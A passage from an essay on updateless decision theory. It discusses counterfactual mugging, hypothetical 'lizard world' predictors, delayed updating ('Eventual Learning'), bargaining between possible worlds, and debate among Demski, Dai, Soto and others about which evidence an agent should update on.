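Demski expects that many people who would pay once will start to feel foolish. For those who don't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, and suspects they will eventually stop treating the digit's other value as a real possibility.

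Wei Dai said that paying every week in this example seemed fine to him. Another reader thought the case resembled a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. That seems right, because the agent learns nothing more about the toss after the first week. If paying once is the right policy, the mounting expense is not a reason to stop, at least while each dollar matters equally. Demski accepted that his next example was more persuasive.

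### Lizard worlds

Suppose an agent's prior gives equal weight to Earth and to Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they give a large reward to any agent whose policy matches what an updating agent would do. When they judge whether a policy matches, they consider every incentive except their own reward. Omega lives on Earth, where it asks for $100.

If the lizards pay $10,000, the sums are the same as in winwonce's table, so the agent refuses even though it can see that it is on Earth. The lizards are contrary predictors, but their rule covers every decision on which updating and updateless agents differ, so they can influence many muggings at once. If they pay $100,000 only to agents that always agree with them, paying Omega is the better policy only if Omega visits Earth at least 21 times, with a new coin each time.

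Demski uses this example to point out an assumption behind the usual verdict on Omega. An agent has normally learned a great deal about the world, including that it now faces the problem as described. The verdict also assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior would sway its decision. That is a large assumption, because a prior broad enough to learn from contains many strange worlds.

An agent that conditions on its observations has three remedies for a bad prior. Suppose everything it has seen is a million times more likely on Earth than in Lizard World. Conditioning reduces the probability of Lizard World from one half to about one in a million, so the lizards' $10,000 is worth about a cent to the agent in expectation. A preference for simplicity also helps, either by giving strange hypotheses little weight at first or by making them predict something the agent can check. Finally, people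 can correct the agent when it overestimates the value of an action.

None of these remedies works for an updateless agent, according to Demski. The agent gives Lizard World a probability of one half whatever it sees, so the lizards' reward still contributes $5,000 to the value of refusing. People can tell the agent that it is overvaluing refusal, but their feedback is another observation and does not change the prior. Demski also doubts that a preference for simplicity would rule out the lizards.

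### Whether a reasonable prior is enough

Dai answered that an updating agent can have similar trouble, as with the god who rewards people for not eating apples. He asked why "good" or "reasonable" priors would not solve the problem automatically, since they would presumably give such beings little weight to begin with. He also doubted that the prior is purely subjective, and thought that working out what it should contain is part of philosophy. On this view, the problem with the lizards comes from a badly chosen prior, and the agent doesn't need a new way to learn.

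The lizards stop affecting the choice if their weight is small enough, but Dai did not specify a prior that would make it so small, and Demski gave a reason to doubt that simplicity alone would. If the lizards reward the same behaviour in many worlds, a description of them need not mention Earth. It could then be short, like the general rule that rewards people for never giving money to strangers.

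Demski saw a possible answer to his own point. If the value of any reward is limited, and the lizards spread theirs over behaviour in many worlds, only a little of the reward depends on what the agent does on Earth. But the lizards could instead reward only agents that never depart from updating in any world. The agent's answer to Omega would then put the whole reward at risk.

Another reader noted that lizards matter only if they outweigh beings that reward the opposite behaviour. Demski agreed that he had overstated how inevitable the problem was, but did not expect everything to cancel out. He thought that unless an agent's broad prior was designed to prevent it, alternative possibilities would probably often influence the agent more than what it knew about its own world. Even this modest claim implies that a reasonable prior still has to be designed.

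### Letting evidence in after a delay

One solution is for the agent to update on everything it sees, but only after a delay. Demski calls this Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses the best policy under the beliefs it gets by updating only on its observations up to an earlier time, f(t). The function f grows without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every observation.

For example, suppose that in week t the agent uses what it had observed by the end of week t/10, rounded down. For the first nine weeks, it uses its original prior. In week 10, it starts to use what it saw in week 1, and by week 100 it uses what it saw in the first ten weeks.

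The delay affects the two kinds of repeated mugging differently. If Omega keeps citing one toss from week 1, and the original prior favours paying, the agent pays $900 over nine weeks and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent never takes the current toss into account when deciding whether to pay. By week 10 it knows it is on Earth, so it can start paying even if the lizards made it refuse until then. By week 100 it also has ten weeks of Omega's record.

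Delayed conditioning therefore lets an agent favour a predictor with a good record without using the result of the present coin toss. It separates the record from the result by when the agent learned each, and needs no special rule for predictors. But it cannot help with a first encounter, because Omega's appearance and the result of the toss are then equally recent.

The delay also has a cost. In the single-toss case, every additional week of paying is worth $4,950 under the original prior, so at the start the agent would want to stop its later self from quitting. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show what an updateless agent can fail to do, without insisting that every rational agent must follow it. He leaves open whether some broad prior would let an ordinary updateless agent meet the same standard.

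Demski also considers a suggestion from the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor that possible worlds bargain with each other instead of adding up their payoffs. In his example, Omega visits five times, and the agent starts with $500 and maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
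| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. This captures the feeling that an agent shouldn't make unlimited sacrifices in one world for the sake of another. Demski hopes a similar rule could limit what lizards may demand, though he admits the idea is undeveloped. In a single mugging, the agent in the tails world gives up money and gets nothing back, so it has no reason to bargain.

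### Learning which prior to use

Demski imagines a critic who says that an updateless agent departs from the best local action only when it has a good reason, and that learning would make it ignore that reason. Demski answers that a reason drawn from the prior is good only if the prior is good. In a thought experiment, we assume that the prior describes the situation correctly, but a real agent can't assume this about its own prior.

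The critic suggests giving a machine exactly our own prior, but we do not know precisely what that is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, the machine will eventually be able to tell which is right, and a compromise between them would be disastrous by the standards of the correct one. The critic agrees that the machine should update on which candidate is correct. Demski replies that we are in the same position as the machine, because we too are still working out which prior we endorse.

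A reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already handle this uncertainty by planning to act on whatever it discovers. A reply in the thread described when that works and when it doesn't. Suppose an agent is equally unsure whether it should value puppies or rainbows, and will find out. It can make 100 units' worth of rainbows or 90 units' worth of puppies. If each set of values concerns only the world where it is correct, making whichever turns out to be valuable is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50.

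Now suppose outcomes in both worlds count equally under each set of values. Always making rainbows produces 200 units if rainbows are what matters, for an average of 100. Acting on the discovery still averages 95, so the agent makes rainbows even after it finds out that it should value puppies. A hypothesis about which prior is correct could apply to other worlds in the same way, so the agent may need to update on that question to learn the answer and act on it.

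### Safe and unsafe updates

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that there is probably no simple and perfect rule for deciding which facts an agent should update on. Acting on new information helps an agent deal with the world it is in, but it can undo arrangements that benefit the agent across several possible worlds. An agent can update on none, some or all of the facts, and each choice trades some of one benefit for the other.

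A critic of Soto's post replied that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can always respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn facts and act on them. But he was concerned that the original prior still determines how the agent uses those facts, and that people have to stop improving that prior long before they know everything relevant.

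Soto made a similar objection below Demski's essay, arguing that a predictor could punish an agent even for updating on which prior it endorses, though such an update may look safe. Suppose revising its prior would earn an agent an average of $5,000, and there is a 1 percent chance of a predictor that pays $1 million to agents that never revise. Never revising then earns $10,000 on average, so revising is a mistake. Someone could invent such a predictor for any kind of update. The agent must use a prior to decide whether to take the predictor seriously, and that may be the prior it hoped to correct.

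Demski was willing to assume that such predictors don't exist when proving theorems, as long as the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly if they did. He suggested accepting some repeated offers and refusing others, to gain part of each benefit. Soto answered that this spreads the conflict over several decisions, and each decision still contains it. He recommended studying which updates are likely to be safe in our actual environment.

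This is a reasonable division of labour, but Soto's argument implies that an agent facing Omega must still estimate how much weight contrary predictors have, whatever rule it follows about kinds of evidence.

### Keeping a prior and learning

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, writing no later than December 2025, states the conflict more strongly, arguing that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. On this view, an agent that learns must eventually act on something like updated beliefs, and it can't do this while still choosing for the benefit of a world it knows is not its own.

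The claim is true if learning means that experience must eventually overcome any prior. An agent that gives enough weight to the lizards will keep serving them forever. But an updateless agent can still behave as if it has learned when its answers influence only worlds with the same history. The agent that opened a magic box every day did this. Demski suggests studying updateless agents by assuming that possible worlds can depend on each other only to a limited extent. He compares this to assuming that a learner's environment contains no deadly traps. That assumption is also untrue in general, but it may be needed to prove that the learner succeeds.

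The commenter's solution is to keep the prior for physical facts but learn about logical ones. An agent following this advice would keep paying when Omega cited the same coin toss, but might eventually stop if Omega cited a digit of π. Omega's appearance is a physical fact, so the agent would not give Omega more weight because of it, but it could revise its estimate of which predictor has the shorter program, which is a matter of logic. The commenter thought that formalizing this position would imply something like Eventual Learning, but had not yet proved it.

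DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, would give up the original prior altogether. He draws on Brian Hedden's view that a person at different times is like several decision-makers, each of whom should do what is best given their evidence at the time. An earlier self may restrict a later one's options, but merely intending the later self to pay does not oblige it to. DiGiovanni also objects to planning from a standpoint that nobody ever occupied, such as that of a person who did not yet know whether they would exist. The same objection applies to the prior that an open-minded agent reconstructs after learning of a new possibility.

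An agent that took this view would not need to revise an old prior, but it would refuse to pay Omega after hearing "tails" unless it had found a way to commit itself to paying in advance.
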